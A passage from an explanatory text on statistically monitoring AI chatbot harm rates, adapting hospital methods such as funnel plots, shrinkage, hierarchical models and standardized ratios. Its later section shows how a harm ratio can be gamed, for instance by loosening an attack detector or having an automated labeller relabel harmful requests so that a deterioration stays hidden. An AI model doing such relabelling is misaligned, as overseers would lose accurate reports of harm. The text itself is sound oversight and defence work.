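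A partial solution is to refit on a schedule but keep the original risk model running. A chart based on the refitted model responds to sudden changes, while one based on the original shows how far harm has moved since the baseline. At each refit, the operator should also apply the outgoing and new models to the same requests and record how much the expected harms change. This record would show, for example, that twelve monthly increases of 3%, which each looked minor, had compounded to 43%.

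The record does not show why the expected harms rose. Running current requests through the baseline system can show whether the chatbot has got worse or the requests have become riskier. The operator can then refit the risk model on the baseline system's answers, which updates the model for new requests without fitting it to the current chatbot's mistakes.

The table compares the approaches. "Riskier requests" means that the system has not changed but its requests have become more dangerous within each stratum.

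| Approach | Slow deterioration | Riskier requests | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk model | Ratio rises, correctly | Ratio rises, wrongly | No valid prediction |
| Refit on recent outcomes | Ratio stays near 1, wrongly | Ratio stays near 1, correctly | Works after enough new data |
| Refit, with the old model kept running | Old model's ratio rises | Old model's ratio also rises | Only the refitted model can help |
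| Refit on replays through the baseline system | Ratio rises, correctly | Ratio stays near 1, correctly | Impossible if the old system cannot use the tool |

Replay works best in the first two cases, but measuring rare harms requires replaying many requests. Replaying a month's adversarial requests would measure that stratum's rate to within about 14%, but replaying the 9 million ordinary English requests would produce only 90 harm events. A reasonable compromise would be to replay adversarial requests often, since their risk probably changes fastest, and check the ordinary strata less often or with the methods for estimating tail risks.

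As with any replay of recent attacks, the result may make the current system look worse than it is, because attackers have adapted to it. The baseline system also has to stay the same, but an operator who replays requests through another company's model can't be sure that it has. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be ordinary randomness.

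Eventually the operator will have to retire the baseline system, perhaps because it is too expensive to run or can't use the tools that most requests now need. Before then, they can replay the same requests through the old baseline and its replacement and record the ratio of their harm rates. Multiplying these ratios links the current system to the original baseline, but the errors accumulate. If each ratio is uncertain by 14% and the errors are independent, the comparison is uncertain by about 28% after four replacements.

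## Comparing deployments with funnel plots and shrinkage

The charts so far follow one system over time. A company that sells one model to hundreds of businesses, or offers it in many countries, also has to decide which deployments to investigate first. A ranking by standardized harm ratio would mostly reflect the deployments' sizes.

Suppose 200 businesses build products on the hypothetical chatbot's model, and all of them have exactly the baseline harm rates. Half are small, with about 120,000 requests a month and 4 expected harms each. The other half are large, with about 12 million requests and 400 expected harms. By chance alone, about five of the small deployments will have 8 or more harm events, a ratio of at least 2.0, and about nine will have one or none. Nearly all the large deployments will have ratios between 0.85 and 1.15. Small deployments will fill both ends of the table, so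 the company might discipline some and praise others for results that are due only to chance.

### Building a funnel plot

In 2005 the statistician David Spiegelhalter published an alternative for hospitals, the funnel plot, which shows how far chance could move each ratio. For AI deployments, the steps are:

1. Plot each deployment as a point, with its expected harms on the horizontal axis and its standardized harm ratio on the vertical axis.
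2. Draw a horizontal line at 1.
3. For each number of expected harms, calculate the range that would contain 95% of deployments if all performed as at baseline, and a wider range that would contain 99.8%.
4. Draw curves through the ends of these ranges and investigate the deployments outside them.

The curves form a funnel that is wide on the left, where deployments are small, and narrow on the right. They depend only on expected harms, so the operator can draw them before seeing any results.

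If harm events are independent, a ratio based on E expected harms has a standard deviation of 1/√E. The approximate limits are therefore 1 ± 1.96/√E for 95% and 1 ± 3.09/√E for 99.8%. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, also give a recipe for exact limits based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. For the upper 95% limit, the analyst finds the smallest count y for which the probability of y or fewer events exceeds 0.975, and then interpolates:

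limit = y − 0.5 + (0.975 − probability of fewer than y) / (probability of exactly y)

With 4 expected harms, the probability of 7 or fewer is 0.949 and the probability of 8 or fewer is 0.979, so y is 8. The limit is 7.5 + 0.026/0.030, or about 8.4 harms, which is 2.09 times the expected number.

| Limits on the ratio | 4 expected harms | 400 expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, approximate | 0.02 to 1.98 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
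| 95%, exact | 0.15 to 2.09 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 99.8%, approximate | −0.55 to 2.55 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| 99.8%, exact | 0 to 2.86 | 0.85 to 1.16 |

The approximate and exact limits agree for the large deployment but not for the small one. With 8 harm events, the small deployment has a ratio of 2.0, which is outside the approximate 95% limits but inside the exact ones. Its exact 99.8% lower limit is zero, so it cannot look unusually safe by that standard, even in a month without any harm.

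Among the 200 identical deployments, about ten would fall outside the 95% limits by chance, but probably none would fall outside the 99.8% limits. Spiegelhalter and colleagues criticize HealthGrades, an American rating system that gives one star to hospitals above a 90% range and five stars to those below it. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group, but HealthGrades put 10% to 15% in each, so between a third and a half of its one-star and five-star ratings were probably false.

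The wider limits make real increases in harm harder to detect. If a small deployment's true harm rate doubled, it would have only an 11% chance of crossing the upper 99.8% limit in a given month.

### When deployments truly differ

Deployments differ in the instructions businesses give the model, the filters they add and the users they attract, and no risk model accounts for all of this. Statisticians call variation beyond what chance would produce *overdispersion*. It can be large. In *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a worked example from CRAN, the main archive of R statistical software, 25 of 54 Arizona hospitals fall outside the ordinary limits for patients' length of stay. Widening the limits to account for overdispersion leaves nine outside.

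Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe two ways to widen the limits. Both start by dividing each deployment's distance from 1 by the standard deviation expected from chance, which gives a score z. If chance alone explains these distances, the average of z² is about 1. The multiplicative method multiplies the width of the limits by the square root of the actual average. The additive method assumes that the deployments' true ratios vary around 1 with a standard deviation of τ, and replaces the chance standard deviation, 1/√E, with √(1/E + τ²). In both cases, the analyst first replaces the most extreme scores, typically the top and bottom 10%, with the nearest remaining scores, so that the worst deployments don't widen the limits enough to fall inside them.

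The table shows how far the approximate 95% limits extend on either side of 1 if the average of z² is 2 or if τ is 0.1.

| Method | 4 expected harms | 400 expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Multiplicative | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Additive | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The multiplicative method suits harms that come in bursts, as when one attacker causes several, because bursts add variation to small and large deployments in the same proportion. The additive method suits lasting differences between deployments, which matter most when there is little chance variation. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, written for the UK's assessment of university research, explains that with the additive method the funnel stops narrowing and its limits become nearly parallel.

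The choice between additive and multiplicative widening of the limits can affect which organisations are investigated. In data on deaths after emergency admission at 168 English hospital trusts in 2006, Mid Staffordshire was outside the 99.8% limits with the additive method but inside them with the multiplicative one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method because it usually fits better.

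Without widening, a deployment with 10,000 expected harms would fall outside the 95% limits at a ratio of 1.02, a difference too small to matter. But widening the limits treats existing differences between deployments as normal. If deployments differ because many businesses have switched off their filters, the wider limits will fail to flag those deployments. Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, offer a partial solution, developed for more than 6,000 American dialysis centres. They estimate the normal spread from the middle of the distribution, so that a group of very bad centres has little effect on it, and they let the spread depend on a centre's size. An extension of the method holds centres responsible for a set share of the variation. Someone still has to choose that share, because it can't be estimated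 from outcome data alone.

### Shrinkage

A funnel plot picks out unusual deployments, but the operator may also want the best estimate of each one's true ratio. For small deployments, the observed ratio is a poor estimate because an extreme result is usually partly due to chance. The same problem arose when the government set English hospital trusts targets for reducing infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, based on each trust's count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the year that became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time, largely because the baseline count had been low by chance.

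Shrinkage moves an uncertain estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data. It relies on a *hierarchical model*, with one level for the deployments and another for the harm events within them. In the gamma-Poisson version, each deployment has a true ratio θ. These ratios follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance 1/a, so a larger a means that deployments are more alike. The number of harm events in a deployment with E expected harms then follows a Poisson distribution with mean θE.

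To estimate θ after observing O harm events, the analyst multiplies the gamma curve by the Poisson probability of O. Leaving out constants, this gives

θ^(a − 1) × e^(−aθ) × θ^O × e^(−Eθ) = θ^(a + O − 1) × e^(−(a + E)θ)

The result is another gamma curve, and its average is the shrunken ratio:

shrunken ratio = (a + O) / (a + E)

The formula has the same effect as adding *a* to both the observed and expected harm counts of every deployment. If *a* is 10, a deployment with 8 harm events against 4 expected moves from a ratio of 2.0 to 18/14 = 1.29. One with 800 against 400 moves only to 810/410 = 1.98, because 10 is small relative to 400.

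The operator can estimate a from the data. For deployments with 4 expected harms, chance gives the ratios a variance of 1/4, or 0.25. If their observed variance is 0.35, the remaining 0.10 reflects true differences, so the estimate of a is 1/0.10, or 10.

The model gives the deployment with 8 harm events against 4 expected an 83% chance of having a true ratio above 1, but only about a 2% chance of having one above 2. These figures depend on the assumption that the true ratios across deployments follow a gamma distribution.

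### The case for shrinkage and against it

The main argument for shrinkage is that it reduces average error and prevents false accusations. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality and compared hierarchical models, which shrink, with models that don't. OR Manager (2016), a trade publication for operating-room managers, gives their results for hospitals with few patients:

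| | With shrinkage | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality hospitals missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Hospitals labelled low-quality that were really average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

For every 100 low-quality hospitals, the model with shrinkage would therefore correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag fewer than one average hospital. The model without shrinkage would correctly flag about 35 and wrongly flag about 22 average hospitals. Glance and colleagues consider shrinkage the better choice if wrongly flagging a hospital does more harm than missing a problem, as it may when payments depend on the result. An AI company can respond to a flag by first reading some logs, which takes little effort, so missing a dangerous deployment may be the worse mistake.

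Xia and colleagues similarly object that shrinkage reduces the average error by slightly improving the estimates for the many ordinary providers, but makes the estimates much worse for the few extreme ones, which are the reason for monitoring. In their example, shrinkage reduces the average squared error by 20%, but by their formulas it roughly doubles the squared error for a provider three standard deviations from the average.

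The average may also be the wrong target for shrinkage. Medicare's public website Hospital Compare reported death rates after heart attacks by shrinking every hospital's rate towards the national average. The smallest hospitals had little data, so they all appeared close to average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) tested a version of this model on six months of new data, comparing 1,302 patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals with similar patients at the largest fifth.

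| Death rate within 30 days | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at the largest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with shrinkage to the national average | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with shrinkage towards hospitals of similar size | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The smallest hospitals had an excess of 8.5 percentage points, but the original model predicted only 1.5. Each small hospital had too few patients to reveal the error, so it showed only when they were combined. Unrecorded differences between patients could explain some of the excess, but the model still failed to predict it.

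An AI operator can run the same check. Suppose 100 small deployments, each with 4 expected harms, have 600 harm events in total instead of the expected 400. Shrinking their ratios towards 1 gives an average of 16/14 = 1.14, which implies only 457 harms. Shrinking towards the group's average of 1.5 instead raises the ratio for a deployment with 8 harm events from 1.29 to 1.64. But a well-run small deployment will then look worse because others in its group had more harms than expected.

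A single gamma curve also assigns little probability to rare, very dangerous deployments. A deployment with 20 harm events against 4 expected has a raw ratio of 5.0, far outside the funnel, but its shrunken ratio is only 2.14. Suppose instead that 99% of deployments follow the original curve and 1% come from a separate group that averages five times the baseline risk. The estimate for this deployment is then about 5.0, while the one with 8 harm events stays at 1.29. This *mixture* model protects against luck almost as well as the single curve, but the operator needs some evidence that the dangerous group exists.

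### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI, although mostly to test scores rather than harm. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that shares information between related tests and is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per test. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shrinks results only within a domain, so estimates for a topic with little data draw on neighbouring topics but not on unrelated subjects. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses similar models to estimate how much an AI system's performance varies between different wordings of a prompt when there are few trials of each.

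The study closest to comparing deployments is by Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. For each group of requests, they combine the group's own estimate with a prediction based on its characteristics:

estimate = γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate, and σ² is the variance of the true differences that the prediction doesn't explain. A group with few labels has a large d, so its shrunken estimate depends mostly on the prediction.

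They first estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's model phi-4 on 34 kinds of task, using answers to 10% of 9,324 questions. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9, mostly because they used information about how hard earlier models had found each question. Shrinking towards the overall average barely helped. This suggests that an AI operator should put more effort into finding good predictors of risk than into the shrinkage formula.

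The second test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. With labels for 10% of the responses, shrinkage cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least data. Those groups also had the lowest satisfaction.

Satisfaction ratings are much easier to estimate than rare harms. Kawano and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may help even more with rare outcomes, but they did not test this. Part of the method could fail for rare harms if an operator estimates d from a deployment's own labels. If the operator finds no harm, d is zero and γ is 1, so a perfect record based on a handful of requests gets no shrinkage. The gamma-Poisson formula avoids this, giving 10/14 = 0.71 for a deployment with no harm events when 4 were expected.

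Shrinkage can't repair a biased sample either. When the team sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, the bias remained as the sample grew. Operators who estimate deployments' harm rates from complaints or flagged conversations alone should therefore correct for how these were selected.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyzes nine agent benchmarks, identifies another limit. The same AI model can score differently with different *scaffolds*, the software that lets it act as an agent. A hierarchical model can separate the AI model's effect from the scaffold's only if enough AI models and scaffolds appear in overlapping combinations. Without that overlap, the hierarchical model still produces estimates, but they come from its assumptions. Similarly, if every business uses a different version of the chatbot, shrinkage can't show whether a high harm rate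 is due to a bad version or a careless business.

### Four ratios from one model

Analysts who use the same hierarchical model can still get different ratios from it. In *Comparison of four methods for deriving hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Manktelow and Hofer (2012) compared four methods that other researchers had recommended. All four used the same hierarchical logistic regression, but their ratios differed significantly.

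An analyst can divide either the observed deaths or the model's shrunken prediction by the expected deaths. Hospital Compare used the prediction, and doing the same for the small AI deployment would mean reporting 1.29 instead of 2.0. Mohammed and colleagues describe a subtler choice between estimating how an average patient would fare at each hospital and estimating how a hospital's own patients would have fared at an average hospital. This is close to the choice between direct and indirect standardization, which gave 1.33 and 1.83 for the quiet deployment in the earlier example.

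*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review for Medicare, discusses the agency's mandate to compare each hospital's results with what the country as a whole would achieve for the same kinds of patients. George and colleagues instead recommend direct standardization for the public website. Direct standardization suits someone choosing between two chatbots, who needs to know how both would handle the same requests. The comparison in Medicare's mandate suits a company checking whether one business's own users suffer more harm than they should.

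### What an extreme ratio proves

A deployment outside the funnel is probably not there by chance, but poor performance may not be the reason. Even with a perfect risk model, case mix can give equally good deployments different ratios, as it did for the quiet and attacked deployments. Manktelow, Evans and Draper, in *Differences in case-mix can influence the comparison of standardised mortality ratios*, used the real patient mixes of 33 children's intensive care units in the UK and Ireland. They assumed that all units treated any given type of patient equally well, but that results for some types differed from the reference population. In their four scenarios, the units' ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.21, 1.00 to 1.14, 1.04 to 1.13 and 1.00 to 1.09. An AI deployment with 400 expected harms and a true ratio of 1.21 would average 484 harm events, above the upper 99.8% limit of about 463, while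 an equally good one with a ratio of 1.07 would usually stay inside the funnel.

A high ratio is also weak evidence of preventable harm if most harm is unavoidable. A 2012 modelling study estimated how often hospitals with the highest 2.5% of mortality ratios would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. It assumed that 6% of deaths are preventable and that the rate of preventable deaths varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 40% of its average. Differences in preventable deaths therefore change a hospital's total death rate by only about 0.06 × 40% = 2.4%. Total death rates vary by about 20%, and risk adjustment explains 80% of that variance, which leaves a spread of about 9%. Preventable deaths can account for at most (2.4/9)², or roughly 7%, of the variation in the ratios, or 8% under a slightly different assumption.

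At that level, at most 9% of the hospitals with the highest ratios would be among the worst for preventable deaths, so at least 10 of every 11 warnings would be false. Picking hospitals at random would be right only 2.5% of the time. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the share of correct warnings could rise to 30%.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested whether a hospital trust's mortality ratio is associated with its share of avoidable deaths. Trained reviewers read the records of patients who had died at 34 English trusts and counted a death as avoidable if they judged it at least 50% likely to have been so. Of about 3,400 deaths, they judged 3.6% avoidable, as Fierce Healthcare's *Common mortality measure doesn't reflect preventable hospital deaths* reports. The study found no significant association.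 LSHTM, the researchers' university, notes that weaknesses in both measures may partly explain this. With about 100 deaths reviewed per trust, a typical trust had only three or four avoidable ones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

Some outcomes are better guides to quality. Lilford and Pronovost name deaths after technically demanding operations, such as heart surgery, and infections caught in hospital. They also recommend checking directly whether staff follow good practice, because a failed check shows the hospital what to fix.

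Like those infections, harmful answers may be more preventable than hospital deaths in general, because a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request. However, the preventable share depends on whose performance is being judged. If an attack works on every product built on a model, the model's developer might be able to prevent the harm, while a business using the model might not. The developer could estimate the share a business could have prevented by replaying the business's harmful exchanges with the recommended instructions and filters, and measuring what fraction are no longer harmful.

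Suppose that share is 30% and the rate of preventable harm varies between businesses by 40%, as in the hospital model. Preventable harm then moves the ratios by about 12%. For deployments with 400 expected harms, chance moves the ratios by 5%, so preventable harm could account for up to 85% of the variation. For those with 4 expected harms, chance moves the ratios by 50%, and preventable harm accounts for about 5% of the variation at most. A high ratio would be a good reason to investigate a large business, but for small ones, checking directly whether their filters are running would be more useful.

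Comparing deployments can also miss a fault they all share. If an update doubles every deployment's harm rate, the ranking stays the same, and a funnel plot centred on the current average looks normal. The operator should keep the centre line at the baseline value of 1 and continue to run a risk-adjusted CUSUM on the combined traffic.

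## How risk adjustment can be gamed

Once a company uses a standardized harm ratio to decide which deployment to investigate, the people who record the risk factors have a reason to record more risk. In the hypothetical chatbot's baseline month, preventing one harm event lowers the ratio from 335/335 to 334/335. Labelling 500 ordinary English requests as adversarial prevents no harm, but it adds about one expected harm and so lowers the ratio by almost exactly as much.

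There are four ways to lower the ratio without making anyone safer:

| Method | In a hospital | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Raise expected harms | Record more illnesses per patient (*upcoding*) | Label more requests as adversarial |
| Lower counted harms | Send dying patients home, if only deaths in hospital count | Raise the harm classifier's threshold |
| Change which cases enter | Turn away the patients most likely to die | Leave banned accounts out of the data |
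| Choose a flattering baseline | Compare with an unusually bad year | Compare with an unusually bad month |

An operator can lower the ratio by leaving out banned accounts. Suppose that in the riskier month it bans the accounts behind half of the successful attacks, and that those accounts sent only a tenth of the adversarial requests. Dropping them removes 300 observed harms but only 60 expected ones, so the ratio falls from 1.0 to 465/705 = 0.66, unless the operator applied the same rule to the baseline. The choice of baseline has a smaller effect. If the operator picks the worst of twelve ordinary months, that month will have about 365 harm events instead of 335 by chance alone, and an unchanged chatbot will have a ratio of about 0.92.

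### Recorded illness in English hospitals

*Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (Campbell, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) describes the design of England's official mortality index, which was partly a response to complaints that an older ratio was open to gaming. The index counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so a hospital gains little by sending dying patients home. But it still adjusts for comorbidity and whether the admission was an emergency, which hospitals record themselves and which are the easiest factors to game. They are also the factors the adjustment most needs. Adding them to a model with only age and sex raised the average C statistic from 0.763 to 0.830 and moved the index by at least 5% at about 35 hospitals.

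Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, measured how much the recording of comorbidity affected risk-adjusted mortality. They fitted one risk model to about 35 million admissions to general hospitals over five and a half years, so patients with the same recorded details had the same expected risk in any year. The risk-adjusted mortality index fell by 24%, from 112 to 85. Observed deaths fell from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions, while expected deaths rose from 3.9 to 4.5. The share of patients with a recorded comorbidity rose from 26% to 35%. When the team left comorbidity out of the model, the index fell by only 18%, from 108 to 89.

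About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore depended on recorded comorbidity. Patients may have become sicker, but Jacques and colleagues think it more likely that hospitals had become better at recording illness. They do not accuse the hospitals of gaming, though hospitals had a financial reason to record more because their payments depended on the same codes.

Not all of the remaining 18% reflects better care either. Death rates in the general population fell by about 10% over the period, and hospitals were probably admitting more patients with mild emergencies for short stays.

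Individual hospitals provide more suspicious examples. In *Patient coding and the ratings game* (2010), the journalist Nigel Hawkes noticed that Mid Staffordshire had a ratio of 19.87 for deaths after hip fracture, against an average of 100. Straight Statistics reports that the hospital attributed this to "substantially improved coding procedures". It also reports that Basildon and Thurrock, which had the worst overall ratio in England in 2009, responded by recruiting more coders rather than more doctors. Brian Jarman, who developed the ratio, replied that inspectors who visited both hospitals had found poor care.

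Other evidence suggests that recoding often achieves little. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined English hospitals that had received a warning about deaths from heart attacks or sepsis. Most appeared to have changed their data afterwards, but the changes made their relative risk of death look 1% to 5% higher. Recoding therefore can't explain the large falls in risk that followed the warnings.

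### Palliative care codes

A code for palliative care can change a hospital's mortality ratio much faster than extra comorbidities can. In the older English ratio, the code marked a patient as likely to die and so raised the expected deaths. Canada left patients out of its ratio if palliative care was their main diagnosis.

According to Straight Statistics, English hospitals used the code for 5% of deaths in 2007–08, 7.8% in 2008–09 and 11.3% in the spring of 2009. The ratio at Walsall, one of the heaviest users, fell by more than 30% in three years. Walsall's medical director believed palliative coding had contributed a third of the improvement.

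HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported Jarman's evidence to the Mid Staffordshire inquiry in 2011. By the third quarter of 2008, Mid Staffordshire was using the code for about 30% of patients, George Eliot Hospital for almost 40% and Walsall for 78%. These percentages are probably shares of the patients who died. Jarman called this a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from the record.

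The innocent explanation is that the coding rules had changed in 2007 to cover more patients with incurable conditions. Some areas also have few hospices, so more people go to hospital to die. Jarman objected that the three hospitals changed their coding a year after the rules did, just as the regulator began investigating Mid Staffordshire. That timing is suspicious, but Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox report in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010* that the inquiry made no formal finding about anyone's intentions.

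Chong and colleagues studied 12.6 million hospital stays in Canada, which began publishing hospitals' ratios in 2007. Between 2004–06 and 2008–10, the national ratio fell by 8.55 points, while palliative coding rose far more than patients' characteristics would predict. When the team recalculated the ratio with palliative patients included, the change ranged from a fall of 6.35 points to a rise of 2.30, depending on the risk they assumed for those patients. Palliative coding therefore explains at least a quarter of the original fall and possibly all of it.

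Their data also allow a rough test for gaming, because only large hospitals had published ratios. The share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40% at these hospitals and from 1.78% to 3.18% at the others. The other hospitals had no published ratio to improve, so new national coding guidelines, issued in 2006, are a more likely cause of the rise that both groups shared. The extra increase of about 0.3 percentage points at the large hospitals could be due to gaming, although the researchers had to infer from hospitals' size which ones had published ratios.

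### Surgeons and high-risk patients

New York's published results for heart surgery led to an early accusation of upcoding. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% in 1989 to 17% in 1991. Green and Wintfeld attributed about 40% of the state's fall in risk-adjusted deaths to changes in how hospitals recorded risk factors. However, hospitals were still new to the reporting system and may have left out many illnesses at first.

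At least some of the improvement was probably real. A study of bypass patients aged 65 or older, summarised in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, found that results in New York improved significantly faster than the national average. By 1992 the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate in the country for this operation.

Surgeons can also improve their results by avoiding the patients most likely to die. With a perfect risk model, this would not improve their risk-adjusted results on average, because a very ill patient would add as much to expected deaths as to actual deaths. Doctors may still avoid such patients if they think the model underestimates the risk. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) reports a survey of New York cardiologists who open blocked arteries. Almost 80% of respondents agreed that publishing death rates had influenced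 their decisions about high-risk patients.

Treatment records also support this. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that in states that published results, patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood were less likely to get a device to support their circulation. The systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* describes a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues that found marginal evidence that average death rates rose after New York and Pennsylvania introduced their report cards.

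Some of the avoided procedures might have been futile, in which case doctors were right to decline them. States that publish results may also differ from others in ways that affect treatment. The survey is harder to dismiss, although the doctors who replied may not be typical and their answers don't show whether their patients were worse off.

### Medicare Advantage

The strongest financial incentive to record illness is in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that predicts the member's medical costs. The insurer submits the diagnoses used to calculate that score. Expected costs here correspond to expected harms in a harm ratio.

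Insurers can gain from adding diagnoses even when the diagnoses are accurate. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom the insurer would receive $10,943 a year. If the insurer reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, or 18% more. The man meets the definition of morbid obesity, but the payment is still too high on average because the risk model's weights are based on traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every condition.

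MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, calls the difference in recording *coding intensity*. In MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the projected risk scores for 2026 are about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A cut of 5.9% that the law requires reduces the difference to about 4%, which will still cost $22 billion. (KFF gives MedPAC's figure as $28 billion, which does not match the chapter.)

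These estimates have fallen recently, partly because Medicare finished phasing in a new risk model that gives less weight to some of the conditions that insurers recorded unusually often. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* notes that newer data also led MedPAC to lower its 2025 estimate from 16.4% to 12.5%, before the required cut is applied.

Researchers at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, produced a lower estimate. They calculated that if the new model had applied in 2022, scores would have been 1.5% to 2.0% too high after the cut. KFF points out that the two estimates are compatible because coding intensity grows over time. The 2022 calculation also used diagnoses that insurers had recorded under the old model, before they had any reason to adapt to the new one. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) calls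 for research on how insurers will respond.

Insurers may record more diagnoses because they document illness thoroughly or because they submit false ones, and the government pays too much in either case. MedPAC says it is often impossible to separate the two causes with the available data.

Member selection adds even more to Medicare Advantage payments than coding does. People whose risk scores overestimate their costs are more likely to join, and MedPAC expects this to add $57 billion to payments in 2026. Insurers may encourage this by designing benefits that appeal less to people whose scores underestimate their costs, but people's own preferences could also produce it. Better records would not remove this excess, because a score can overestimate a person's costs even when every diagnosis is correct.

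### A looser attack detector

An AI operator could use the adversarial label in the same way. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot also gets worse in the riskier month, when 3% of requests are adversarial, and the harm rate in every stratum rises by half. Observed harms are then 11.48 per 100,000 requests. The risk model predicts 7.65, so the standardized harm ratio is 1.5, and a CUSUM with a limit of 6.9 would normally signal within days.

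Now suppose the operator loosens the attack detector, which then labels a further 2% of traffic as adversarial, all of it ordinary English requests. Expected harms rise to 11.63 per 100,000 and the ratio falls to 0.99. The table shows the month's totals.

| Recorded stratum | Expected, old detector | Observed, old detector | Expected, looser detector | Observed, looser detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
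| Ordinary, English | 80 | 120 | 78 | 117 |
| Ordinary, other languages | 85 | 128 | 85 | 128 |
| Adversarial | 600 | 900 | 1,000 | 903 |
| All requests | 765 | 1,148 | 1,163 | 1,148 |

The overall ratio no longer shows the deterioration, although users suffered the same harm. The two ordinary strata still show it, with harms 50% above expectations. But an operator that can change labels after seeing the responses could hide that too, by relabelling about 82 of the harmful ordinary requests as adversarial. This would bring both ordinary strata back to their expected numbers of harms and leave the adversarial stratum slightly below its expected number. An automated labeller that reads the response could do this without anyone intending it.

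There is no documented case of an AI developer gaming a risk-adjusted harm rate in this way. Hardly any developers publish such a rate, so they have had little reason to game one. Gaming is a risk to plan for if regulators or customers start relying on these ratios.

A security team would also have a good reason to loosen its detector in the riskier month. Attacks have tripled, so the team may reasonably accept flagging some harmless requests in order to catch more attacks. The counts would be the same whether the team loosened the detector to protect users or to improve the ratio.

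### What each defence catches

Each defence works against some of the four methods:

| Defence | Raised expected harms | Lowered counted harms | Selected cases | Flattering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model frozen and registered in advance | Only if the detector is frozen too | No | No | Yes |
| Crude and adjusted rates published together | Prompts questions | No | No | Partly, if they cover many months |
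| Risk factors recorded by someone else | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audits of relabelled requests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside access to samples | Yes | Yes, with enough harmful responses | Only if samples cover all traffic | No |

Freezing the risk model would not have prevented the looser detector from hiding the deterioration, because only the labels changed. The operator therefore also needs to register the detector version, the harm policy, the baseline period and the rules for excluding requests. OpenAI's registered forecasts show that a developer can commit itself publicly in advance. A frozen detector will miss more attacks as attackers learn to evade it, but those misses raise the ratio, so the operator has no incentive to let them accumulate. The operator can use a newer detector to protect users and keep the old one for the ratio.

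**Publishing both rates** would show that the chatbot's crude harm rate had risen to 3.4 times its baseline while the adjusted ratio had stayed near 1. Readers would see that the adjustment attributed the whole rise to riskier traffic, and could ask for evidence. The two rates would not show that the adversarial share was 3% instead of the recorded 5%. England's index uses a similar defence. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that the index does not adjust for palliative care, because hospitals record it so differently, and that each hospital's palliative coding rate is published alongside the index. Leaving the adversarial label out of the chatbot's adjustment in the same way would remove the incentive to inflate it, but the ratio would then mostly follow the number of attacks.

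**Having someone else record the risk factors** removes the direct conflict of interest, as long as the outsider's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the operator. Medicare is trying a weaker version. From 2027 it will ignore diagnoses that insurers add from medical records without linking them to a visit. CMS expects this to cut payments by 1.5%. But KFF found that these unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of those added from records in 2022, and insurers could respond by linking more diagnoses to visits. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* warns that insurers may recapture some of the lost payments.

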